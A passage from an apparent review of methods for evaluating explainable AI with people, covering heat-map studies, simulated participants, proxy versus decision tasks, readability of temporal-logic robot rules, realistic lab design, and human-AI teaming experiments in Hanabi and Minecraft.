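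People were poor judges of their own understanding. When the heat maps were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the maps were fully correct. Their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were fully correct, and mostly did not correlate with it otherwise.

These results are good evidence against treating a correctness score as a measure of understanding. Many participants were still guessing even when the explanations had a perfect score, and a 15-point difference in correctness had a detectable effect in one part of the scale but not in another. The results do support using correctness to discard bad explanations, since very few people learned anything from the worst heat maps.

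The experiment has important limits. It measured a heat map's correctness by its overlap with a known region. Researchers who study real models rarely know the true region, so they usually score heat maps by altering inputs and observing the output, and the two kinds of score can disagree. Every group saw a heat map, so the study can't show whether a bad one is worse than none. The simulated AI was always right, and participants predicted its answers without having to decide whether to rely on them. The data were also deliberately abstract, so Baer's participants had no knowledge to help them notice when a heat map made no sense, as a fraud analyst might when the panel highlights an irrelevant feature.

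### Whether every method needs a human test

Research on model internals and scientific discovery is exempt from human testing because it has no user to test. Some practical claims don't require participants either. For example, sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into components that researchers try to label, and some researchers hoped to steer models by adjusting those components. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite tests in which simpler methods steered models better. A user study would have added little to that result. The exemption ends when researchers claim that their work helps anyone understand a model or make decisions, including developers who use an explanation to find bugs.

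Sokol and Vogt would narrow the role of user studies further. They argue for testing the algorithm that produces an explanation mainly by computation, and the way a system presents the explanation with people. One of their examples is the counterfactual explanation, which on the fraud desk might be "this purchase would have scored under 500 if the addresses had matched". They argue that people have already tested this format thoroughly, so a new algorithm for producing counterfactuals needs only computational checks. This would avoid a lot of repeated work. But they also stress that results depend on context, and that success with one group of users doesn't guarantee success with another. LIME and SHAP could fill the same panel in the same format with quite different features, and a test of the format alone wouldn't show which list helps analysts. Sokol and Vogt do allow for tests of whole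 systems, and a claim about better fraud decisions would need one.

The cost of human tests is a better reason to delay them than to skip them. Researchers can't run a user study on every variant of an early method, and quick experiments can produce useful ideas before a field has settled its theory. Defenders of this approach point to deep learning, where working methods came before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in measurably better predictions, and that XAI has no equivalent.

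They suggest checking a computed score against people's performance on a specific task before relying on it for that task. At the merchant, researchers could show analysts panels with different faithfulness scores and measure the revenue lost to wrong decisions. If losses fell reliably as the score rose, developers could use the score to screen later versions of the panel. They would still need to test the final version with analysts and recheck the score if the task changed.

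Another objection is that human samples are biased and rarely representative. Suh and colleagues answer that the datasets used to measure accuracy, such as the image collection ImageNet, have the same problem, and that researchers use them anyway. This shows a double standard, but the comparison is imperfect because thousands of teams can reuse a dataset and compare their results directly, while each user study needs new participants. A biased sample is a good reason to limit a study's conclusions to people like its participants, but it doesn't justify having no evidence about people at all.

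Suh and colleagues also compare XAI to medicine, where no company would distribute a new drug without clinical trials, even if it was sure the drug worked. Drug companies run those trials partly because regulators demand them. XAI researchers seem to feel less of this pressure, as only three of the 34 people in the practitioner survey named complying with regulations as a goal of their explanations.

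### Simulated participants

If human participants are the bottleneck, software might replace some of them. Longo and colleagues proposed adding virtual participants to human studies, partly to cover groups that small samples miss. Simulated user studies are still uncommon. About 4% of the papers in the machine-learning conference review claimed to use one.

Nofshin and colleagues used simulation to choose which explanations to test on people. Their simulated users were small decision trees that learned from 10 examples. The explanations were feature attributions built to be faithful, sparse (using few features), robust (staying similar for similar cases), or both sparse and robust. The trees' tasks included predicting a model's output and spotting whether it had used a forbidden feature. The team then tested four of the set-ups on 156 people, using a game about treating sick aliens so that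 nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held among the human participants, and none went significantly the other way. With a median of 10 people per group, the study could easily have missed real differences, so the other ten predictions weren't necessarily wrong. Among the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 held. That figure deserves less weight because the researchers selected people by the outcome they were trying to predict, but it suggests that the trees behaved more like people who had worked out how to use the explanation than like people who hadn't. None of the five predictions about working under time pressure held in the full sample, which is discouraging for simulating time-pressured work such as fraud review.

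More recent work uses language models as participants. *ConSim* (2025) had OpenAI and Google models, rather than people, use explanations, at a scale impractical with human participants. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study, and states that the models don't replace one. It supports this approach partly with a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues, in which language models reproduced the conclusions of a human XAI study. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this was a single study in one domain and didn't address how to rank competing explanations.

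*Beyond Proxy Metrics* compared 14 models with the human results of five XAI studies and found that agreement varied with the model and the task. It also analyses when a simulation will rank explanations correctly. In simplified form, suppose people average $h_A$ with explanation A and $h_B$ with explanation B, and the simulation's errors on the two are $e_A$ and $e_B$. The ranking is safe if

$$|e_A - e_B| < |h_A - h_B|$$

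Suppose people score 75% with panel A and 70% with panel B. A simulation that overestimates both scores by 20 points still ranks A first, but one that overestimates A by 2 points and B by 8 gives 77% and 78%, and picks the wrong panel. Simulations are therefore least reliable when two explanations are close, which is also when a study needs the most human participants. Without some human data, a researcher can't know how large the errors are.

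A simulation's value also depends on what it reproduces. *XAI-Arena* (2026) asked language models to rate explanations and found that their ratings were strongly associated with human ratings in aggregate. But those ratings measured perceived quality, and in Baer and colleagues' experiment people's ratings were a poor indicator of whether they could predict the AI. Ratings from a model that imitated people perfectly would be an equally poor indicator.

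Outside XAI, comparisons of language models with human participants give mixed results. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges that model answers have matched human answers in a range of experiments, but shows that models can differ substantially from one another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists several negative findings, including a warning, from a comparison with 3,200 people across 16 identities, that language models can misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with GPT-4o and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating people accurately. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of 2026, so newer ones may do better. But a more capable model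 could also be a worse stand-in for the many people who misread a heat map or give up on it.

The safest use of simulated participants is to find faults in a study before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines models' written reasoning to see whether a question means the same thing to simulated members of different demographic groups. A researcher at the merchant could use this approach to find out that "Was the panel useful?" is ambiguous, since some analysts might take "useful" to mean accurate and others quick to read. She could also drop panels that perform badly with every simulated user. But a simulation can only predict whether analysts under time pressure catch more fraud with the panel, and confirming that prediction requires testing real analysts.

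## Choosing a task that tests the claim

Recruiting real analysts doesn't help much if their task can't show that the claim is wrong. "The panel helps analysts decide" is hard to refute as worded, because happier analysts, better predictions of the forest's scores and lower losses could all seem to support it.

### From a claim to a task

A testable version of the claim specifies the people, the decision, the comparison and the outcome. For the merchant, the claim could be that analysts working on the review band lose a smaller share of possible revenue with the panel than with the usual screen. This wording largely determines the task. Analysts have to approve, reject or escalate purchases from that band, some with the panel and some without, and the merchant has to find out later which purchases were fraudulent. If a large enough study finds no fall in losses, the claim is wrong, even if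 analysts like the panel.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize this idea in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it could improve a specified decision. They calculate the best performance any decision-maker could achieve with the explanation, and how far that exceeds what people already achieve without it. They distinguish these theoretical limits from the improvement people show when they receive the explanation. If perfect use of the panel would barely improve on the analysts' present record, the merchant doesn't need to run the experiment. If the limit is high but analysts don't improve, they aren't managing to use the information the panel provides.

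### Predictions and ratings

Testing the more modest claim that people can predict the model's answers requires a different task, usually forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) pairs it with counterfactual simulation, in which people change an attribute of the input to get a different answer from the AI. But people can score well on both tasks without understanding the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests so that people could not do well without understanding the model. An explanation can give away the answer. If the fraud panel listed all of SHAP's contributions, a participant could add them to the average score and get the forest's output by arithmetic. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and asked for forward predictions on another. People can also match the model by guessing the correct answer. If the forest were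 right about 85% of purchases, someone who identified fraud perfectly but knew nothing about the forest would still match it 85% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. They also required an answer to every item and measured each person's accuracy before showing any explanations.

They tested five explanation methods on film reviews and on personal records used to predict income. The participants were 32 trained undergraduates, who gave over 2,100 responses. On the income data, LIME raised the accuracy of participants' predictions by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% before explanations. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual predictions by almost 10 points, from an average of 63%. No other method produced a significant gain when they split the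 results by type of data or by type of test.

Even the two gains are less certain than they look. Those two breakdowns contain 20 comparisons, so on average one would be significant by chance if no explanation worked. Everyone also saw the explanations in the second half of the session, after they had practiced more. Practice can't have helped much, though, because several of the other changes were close to zero or negative.

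Different tests of understanding can also give conflicting results. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a system that explained how an AI played a modified game of tic-tac-toe. Among 69 people with no AI background, those who used the revised version described the AI's reasoning better but seemed to predict its next move less well. A team's decision to adopt the revision might therefore have depended on which test it used.

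The result may also depend on who does the predicting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour and had other models use the explanations to predict it. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Whether people differ in the same way is unknown, but the possibility is a good reason to be careful about replacing fraud analysts with beginners in a study.

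Preference ratings are easier to collect than predictions. They show whether people like an explanation, and perhaps whether they would choose to open it, but they are poor evidence that it helps. Hase and Bansal found that ratings didn't predict how much an explanation improved counterfactual predictions. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people chess tactics and gave some of them empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous." They conclude that most explanations make users more satisfied, regardless of quality.

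### When a proxy task gives a different answer

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) was an early direct comparison of a proxy task and a decision task. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who saw explanations got one kind for half the meals and the other kind for the rest.

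In the proxy experiment, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
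| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The proxy task showed no difference in performance between the explanations, but in the decision task people caught the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar meals. Preferences also reversed in the decision task, where most people preferred the list of ingredients even though they caught mistakes less often with it. A developer who relied on either the proxy scores or the decision-makers' preferences would have missed the advantage of showing similar meals.

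Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will decide, but when making their own decisions they can skip it and accept the recommendation. The researchers found a hint of support for this when they asked 11 people to think aloud during the decision task. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as the proxy group had, possibly because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Researchers often ask analysts to think aloud in pilot studies to find problems. This can reveal a confusing label, but it may also make analysts use the panel more carefully than they would at work.

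The experiment has several weaknesses. The two tasks differed in more than what people had to do, because only the proxy group knew the true fat content and the explanations were worded slightly differently. Each person in the decision task saw only about three AI errors with each kind of explanation. People without the AI were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing, so they had much less knowledge to check the AI against than fraud analysts have. Explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, but people would have scored 75% by always copying the AI. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

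Later evidence mostly supports this, though less directly. In a review of earlier work, Baer and colleagues describe a study in which Kares and colleagues compared three methods for highlighting the important parts of an image. Which method came out best depended on whether the methods were judged by self-reports, proxy tasks or computed scores.

There is also some evidence that the two kinds of task agree when an explanation is bad enough. Baer and colleagues found in their experiment that badly misplaced heat maps made people worse at predicting what the AI would do. They also cite two decision studies, one on identifying birds and one on architectural styles, in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate. Proxy tasks are therefore probably useful for eliminating very poor explanations, but risky for choosing between two decent ones.

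Decision tasks, however, reveal little about why a result occurred. If the panel doesn't reduce losses, analysts may have ignored it, misread it or already known what it showed. Asking them to predict a few of the forest's scores after the main task would help separate these possibilities without drawing their attention to the panel beforehand.

### Testing whether people can check a robot's rules

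Researchers in formal methods, which use mathematical logic to specify and check systems, often claim that logical rules make a robot's behaviour interpretable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a language for rules about time. None had tested the claim with people other than the authors.

They chose a task that could refute a practical version of the claim, that people can use the rules to check whether a robot will do what they want. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules limiting the robot's possible plans. They had to judge whether every plan that followed the rules would win. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), where $G$ means "at every moment in this interval" and $F$ means "at some moment in this interval". A simple invented example is

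$$G_{[0,30]}(\text{distance to opponent} > 1) \wedge F_{[0,30]}(\text{at the flag})$$

These rules keep the robot away from opponents for 30 steps and make it reach the flag. But to win, the robot must also bring the flag home, which the rules don't require. Some plans that follow the rules would therefore fail, so the right answer is that the rules are invalid.

The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal methods research groups. Thirteen rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases. The rules appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed the robot to lose.

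On average, people were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so calling them all valid would have scored about 50%. People did lean toward answering "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake for someone checking a robot. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

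Translating the rules into English didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. The rules were also short. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they amounted to no more than a paragraph of text, much shorter than those of any real system.

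The follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether making people work through examples would help them. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases in a simpler game, with only two possible answers for each case. One group only judged the rules. Another drew sample routes first, and a third also had software check that their routes obeyed the rules. The groups' average scores were 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

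In the follow-up study, people in every group did better than chance but still made far too many mistakes for most practical uses. The rise from 45% to 65% between the two studies doesn't show that people had improved, because chance was 50% in the follow-up and the game had changed. The follow-up also doesn't show that drawing routes is useless. After the researchers excluded people who had given up, each group had only about 15 members, so a real benefit of ten points could easily have gone undetected.

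Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that the task is unusually demanding, because people must consider every plan the rules allow. People do better on easier tasks. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students of another formal language recognised its symbols 89% of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. People with some training also do better when they check whether one sequence of events obeys a rule. These results support the claim that trained people can read formal rules, but not the claim that people can safely approve a robot by reading its rules, which Siu and colleagues argue is closer to what an operator would have to do.

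### Realistic in which respect

Siu and colleagues decline to apply their percentages directly to real robots. Their participants were new to the task, did not know how often the rules were usually valid, and earned money for correct answers but lost nothing for wrong ones. Listing these differences is more informative than calling the experiment unrealistic. Holleman and colleagues object to vague talk of ecological validity, and the same objection applies to "realistic", which means little until a researcher says which features of which situation the study reproduces.

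The cases could be chosen using Brunswik's representative design, which involves carefully sampling situations. At the merchant, this would mean randomly sampling purchases from the review band over an ordinary month. A more conventional experiment might construct purchases in which new accounts, mismatched addresses and expensive orders appear in every combination equally often. That makes the effect of each feature easier to estimate, but some combinations may almost never occur at the merchant. Analysts have learned which features tend to go together, and this knowledge could mislead them on the constructed cases.

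Representative cases don't have to weaken internal validity, because the researcher can still decide at random which purchases appear with the panel. The main drawback is that the study needs many cases. If fraud makes up 15% of the band, 200 purchases will contain only about 30 frauds, which gives analysts few chances to catch or miss one.

A researcher who can't reproduce everything should at least answer these questions about both the workplace and the experiment:

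- What information does the person have besides the AI's output?
- How often does each outcome occur?
- Which responses can the person give?
- What does each kind of error cost, and who pays for it?
- How much time is there, and what else needs attention?
- How often is the AI wrong, and in which cases?

Published experiments often differ from the workplace in several of these respects at once. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), each of the two possible answers was correct on half the trials, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. A fraud analyst may wait weeks to find out, or never find out. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) criticises the field's reliance on isolated decisions, which leave out time limits, workload and the way people are introduced to a system.

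The AI's errors need particular care because they are often what the researcher most wants to study, and a good model makes few of them. Researchers can invent errors, use a worse model or show the real model's errors more often. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) took the last approach, on the grounds that a worse model would produce errors and explanations unlike those of a system anyone would use.

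Showing errors more often can still change which explanation looks best. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people decide correctly with probability $r$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is

$$A = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

With Buçinca and colleagues' numbers and an AI that is right 75% of the time, showing people similar meals gives 74.3% accuracy and showing ingredients gives 72.8%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, similar meals give 77.3% and ingredients 79.4%. The order reverses when the AI's accuracy is about 83%. This is only an illustration, because the small advantage of ingredients when the AI was right wasn't statistically significant. It also assumes that people would check a more accurate AI just as carefully, which is doubtful. But it shows why researchers should report $r$ and $w$ separately, so that readers can work out what the results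 might mean for a model with a different error rate.

### Moving X-ray reading into the laboratory

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and wants to know whether a heat map helps its radiologists. A researcher plans a laboratory study that keeps the hospital's radiologists, real X-rays, usual screens and AI. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to the other features of the work.

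| Feature | In the hospital | In the laboratory | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Current X-ray, earlier ones and the doctor's note | Simplified: current X-ray only | How much the heat map adds to what radiologists already know |
| Frequency of outcomes | 3% show a collapsed lung | Simplified: 50% do | How many alarms are genuine, and how readily radiologists raise one |
| Responses | Report a finding, ask for another scan or consult a colleague | Simplified: yes or no | Whether the heat map saves scans and colleagues' time |
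| Costs of errors | A miss can endanger a patient, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan | Simplified: the same small loss of pay for either error | The balance between misses and false alarms |
| Time pressure | A long queue with interruptions | Partly kept: the usual time per X-ray, without interruptions | Whether radiologists look at the heat map on a busy shift |
| The AI's errors | Wrong on 5% of X-rays | Partly kept: real errors, on 25% of X-rays | The overall benefit, and how carefully radiologists check the AI |

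The most obvious problem is the change in how common collapsed lungs are. Suppose radiologists in the laboratory find 90% of collapsed lungs and raise a false alarm on 10% of the other X-rays. If 50 out of 100 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, they would raise 45 correct alarms and five false ones, so 90% of their alarms would be genuine. If they performed equally well in the hospital, where 30 out of 1,000 X-rays might show one, they would raise 27 correct alarms and 97 false ones, so only 22% would be genuine. They might not perform equally well, because people who rarely see a collapsed lung may become less inclined to report one.

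The researcher can correct for the first of these problems with arithmetic, but not for the change in behaviour. To check for that change, the researcher could give some radiologists a set of X-rays in which 3% show a collapsed lung, as is usual at the hospital. This would need many more X-rays, since a set of 200 would contain only about six collapsed lungs.

Missing information is harder to correct afterwards. In the hospital, an earlier X-ray might already show the radiologist that a suspicious line is an old scar. If the study leaves that X-ray out, a heat map that ignores the scar looks very helpful, although she would have learned nothing new from it in the hospital. The researcher can avoid this by including the earlier X-rays, which adds some reading time but doesn't make the comparison less fair.

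The simplified study could still show whether radiologists detect more collapsed lungs with the heat map when they have only the current X-ray, or whether they notice real AI errors more often with one heat map than with another. It couldn't show that the heat map would reduce unnecessary scans, because nobody in the laboratory could order a scan. If the hospital is buying the system to avoid unnecessary scans, the researcher should restore that option before worrying about interruptions.

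*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that applying any controlled experiment to the real world will always be "a leap of faith". It also asks researchers to give participants a fair chance to understand the experiment's artificial world. In the X-ray study, this means telling the radiologists that half the images show a collapsed lung and that both kinds of error carry the same penalty. Otherwise, some will read the images as they would in the hospital, others will guess at the new rules, and the researcher won't know which situation the results describe.

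## Making a laboratory task resemble real teamwork

In the X-ray study, the radiologists' only interaction with the AI is taking its advice. To support conclusions about teams, a laboratory task must also make each member's actions depend on the other's.

### What a team task has to contain

First, the task must make team members need each other. Blocks World for Teams, an open-source research environment, is a borderline case. People and software agents search rooms for coloured blocks and carry them to a drop zone in a set order. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, reviewed environments like this for Sonalysts, a company planning research on military teams that include AI. They point out that one player could probably finish the job alone, though more slowly. A person can then easily ignore a bad partner, and the team's completion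 time may mostly reflect that person's speed.

In a cooking task by Carroll and colleagues, based on the video game *Overcooked*, a person and a software agent put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it. The researcher can control how much coordination the task requires by choosing among five kitchen layouts. If an explanation helped only in the layouts that require the most, that would be good evidence that it works by improving coordination.

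Team members also need to know different things and have some way to share them. In Blocks World, players see what is in a room only while they are inside it. If everyone could see everything, an explanation of what the AI had found would be redundant. Players communicate by choosing messages from a fixed list, which makes them easy to count, but a person can't ask what the AI meant or suggest a new plan. Free conversation allows both but takes far more work to analyse. Researchers surveyed for an earlier report in the same series, *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023), stressed the need for software to transcribe and code what teammates say.

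Finally, people need time to learn their partner's habits. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played a cooperative card game, two rounds with each of three partners. The paper describes this as limited repeated interaction compared with a long partnership whose tasks vary. If scores are still rising when a session ends, the researcher has measured people getting to know their partner. An explanation might matter much more at that stage than six months later, when they already know the partner's habits.

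### What laboratories use now

Games were the most common application in Hughes and Habli's review of human-AI teaming experiments, with 10 papers. Classification had eight, and aviation, military and space work had seven combined. Puzzles and education had six each, and disaster response and security had five each. Of the 54 experiments, 29 used a simulation or a task made for the experiment, and 17 used a commercial game. Thirty-four of the 54 teamed one person with one AI.

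Their table labels 22 of the experiments as having sequential interdependence, 14 as reciprocal and 18 as intensive. One reviewer assigned all the labels, which leave room for judgement. For example, he classed an experiment with the card game Hanabi as sequential, presumably because the players take turns, although they also respond to each other throughout. He also judged a team's life span by how long such a team would probably last in the real world, so a "long-term" team may have worked together for less than an hour.

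None of the experiments had a manager outside the team, although most employees would recognise that arrangement. Hughes and Habli also question whether many of these teams are really teams. They would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments if a team must include an AI that has unique abilities and that people perceive as a teammate. In some of the 25, the AI is hard to distinguish from a tool, and in others the person and the AI do the same job.

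Asiala and colleagues developed criteria for choosing a testbed, the software environment in which a team works. They rate testbeds on how much team members depend on each other, how sophisticated the AI agents can be, and how directly the task transfers to the job of interest. For their own research, they want high interdependence and at least moderately sophisticated agents, and care less about resemblance to a particular job. These priorities suit a general question about what makes people trust a teammate. Resemblance matters much more when a researcher is testing an explanation for use at one merchant's fraud desk.

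McCarthy and colleagues' more detailed criteria cover cost, data collection, team roles, task features, scenario writing, data export, software architecture and how easily different agents can be connected. They want a task that is easy to learn but can become challenging, with adjustable time pressure and uncertainty. The criteria come from a small survey of researchers. Of the 19 invited, 11 answered at least part of it, and eight finished. Several respondents advised Sonalysts to look at existing testbeds before building another, which led to the review.

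Commercial games give researchers a rich environment that a studio has already paid to build. Asiala and colleagues warn, however, that researchers may not be able to change the game or extract data from it. Complex games also take a long time to learn, and differences between players who are still struggling with the controls can hide the effect of an explanation. Asiala and colleagues recommend considering the approach behind MazeWorld, a testbed whose developers first listed the teamwork they wanted to study, then chose behaviours that would reveal it, and only then designed a game that required those behaviours. The developers stopped before finishing the game, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

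### Learned and rule-based partners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and in the two-player version each player holds five cards. Together, the players build one pile per colour in ascending order. The score is the sum of the top cards, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and gets one back by discarding or by playing a 5. The game ends when the team plays a third wrong card.

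Each player therefore has information the other needs, and can share it only through hints and through what the other infers from a play or discard. Suppose your partner points out your only red card. You learn its colour, but you might also reasonably conclude that your partner wants you to play it. Teams do well when both players draw the same conclusions. The rules also remove tone of voice, appearance and small talk, so people judge a partner mostly by how it plays.

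Programs can get very good at Hanabi by practising with copies of themselves, but they often develop conventions that other players don't know. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other. A program's high score with copies of itself is therefore poor evidence that it will cooperate well with a person.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared two of the strongest Hanabi programs as partners for people. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with the score as a reward), and its developers designed the training to help it cooperate with new partners. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

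The researchers recruited 29 adults, 19 of whom rated themselves as experienced players. Each person played a practice game, then three games with each program, in a session of 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The researchers varied which program came first and didn't tell people which one they were playing with. People rated the program after every game and compared the two at the end.

Scores did not differ significantly between the programs (p = 0.71), but a study of this size could miss a modest difference, so this doesn't show that the two were equally good. People's opinions of the two programs differed much more clearly. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, said they understood it better and thought it was the better player. The only final question without a clear winner was which program had required more mental effort, and some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up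 on cooperating with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Even players who scored well with Other-Play could prefer SmartBot. Three players scored 24 with Other-Play, the highest score anyone reached with it, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

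Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, although the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. They note that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. This is weak support, because the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, hardly differ.

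The experiment also denied people the usual ways of getting used to a partner. Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. Other-Play was trained on the assumption that its partners had prepared to cooperate with strangers in the same way, and some versions of it use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". People would be unlikely to guess this, but they could learn it in a minute if someone explained it. Scores rose from the first set of games to the second, so people were probably still learning when the experiment ended.

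The study also had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show how much of the dislike was specific to AI. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. That baseline is unreliable because, according to *The Hanabi Challenge*, online players often abandon games once a perfect score is no longer possible.

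In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played four games with one program and four with another, from a set of eight types that included one making random moves. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to learned programs whose training discourages private conventions, so people don't dislike learned partners in general. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. The paper describes this as largely in line with the 2021 study, but that study had found a clear preference for SmartBot. The earlier preference may have depended on having so many experienced players, or on asking everyone to compare the same two programs directly.

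The follow-up confirmed that a team's score is a weak guide to what people think of their partner. The correlation between the two was 0.35, and only 0.20 without the random program. Visible blunders seem to matter more than their number would suggest. Players could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43% of the clicks after the AI played a card were for cards that were clearly unplayable from the information it had. Siu and colleagues also estimate that if a program discarded obviously playable cards one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating would fall by nine points on a scale that ends at 35. This extrapolates beyond most of the data, since only the random program made that mistake on more than about 0.5% of moves in the tests used for the estimate.

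People's opinion of a partner may not match its results. This is the finding most likely to hold at work, so a researcher needs to measure both opinion and results. A merchant that looked only at losses could install a system that analysts quietly stop using. The ranking of SmartBot and Other-Play shouldn't carry over, because it depends on the conventions of one card game. People at work can also usually ask a colleague what a confusing system is doing, and they have more than three attempts to work it out themselves. Siu and colleagues advise caution about applying their results beyond Hanabi, though they point out that some people who played the video game Dota 2 alongside a learned AI had similar complaints.

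### A robot that explains itself in Minecraft

The Hanabi players had no explanation to help them with a confusing partner. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people received explanations while they worked with a simulated robot to build a four-level house with 89 parts in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things. Both could gather materials, and the robot could craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. They exchanged materials through a shared chest. The person could see the robot's view of the world but couldn't send it messages, and the robot communicated only through its explanations.

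Two small decision trees, each with four possible outputs, controlled the robot. The first inferred what the person was doing. The second used that inference to choose the robot's next action, with different rules for each of five phases of the build. The researchers designed the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot with 30 people so that the robot would cooperate well.

People worked with no explanation, a short status phrase giving the trees' current results, or a diagram of the trees with the active branches highlighted. Both kinds of explanation were faithful by design because the trees controlled the robot. Few explanations of a complex learned system could be guaranteed faithful in this way.

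The first experiment tested whether explanations improved situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted to ask what was happening, how the robot was making decisions and what it would do next. Explanations made no significant difference to people's knowledge of what was happening, which they could already see on the screen. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the robot made decisions, and the diagram also helped them predict what it would do.

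The researchers kept the questions out of the building task because interruptions can harm performance. This was sensible, but it means they measured understanding in one group of people and teamwork in another. People busy laying planks may have learned much less from the diagram than people who were free to study it while they watched.

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, built the house themselves. Each person first built it alone, then three times with the robot: once with each kind of explanation and once without, in random order. The researchers told participants they were working with three different robots, although the program was the same each time. Half the participants received information about both trees, and the other half only about the one that chose the robot's actions.

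The solo building times fell into two clusters, which the researchers used to divide people into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the diagram, and the diagram didn't help them. Experts were slower when they had an explanation, and slower with information about both trees than with information about one.

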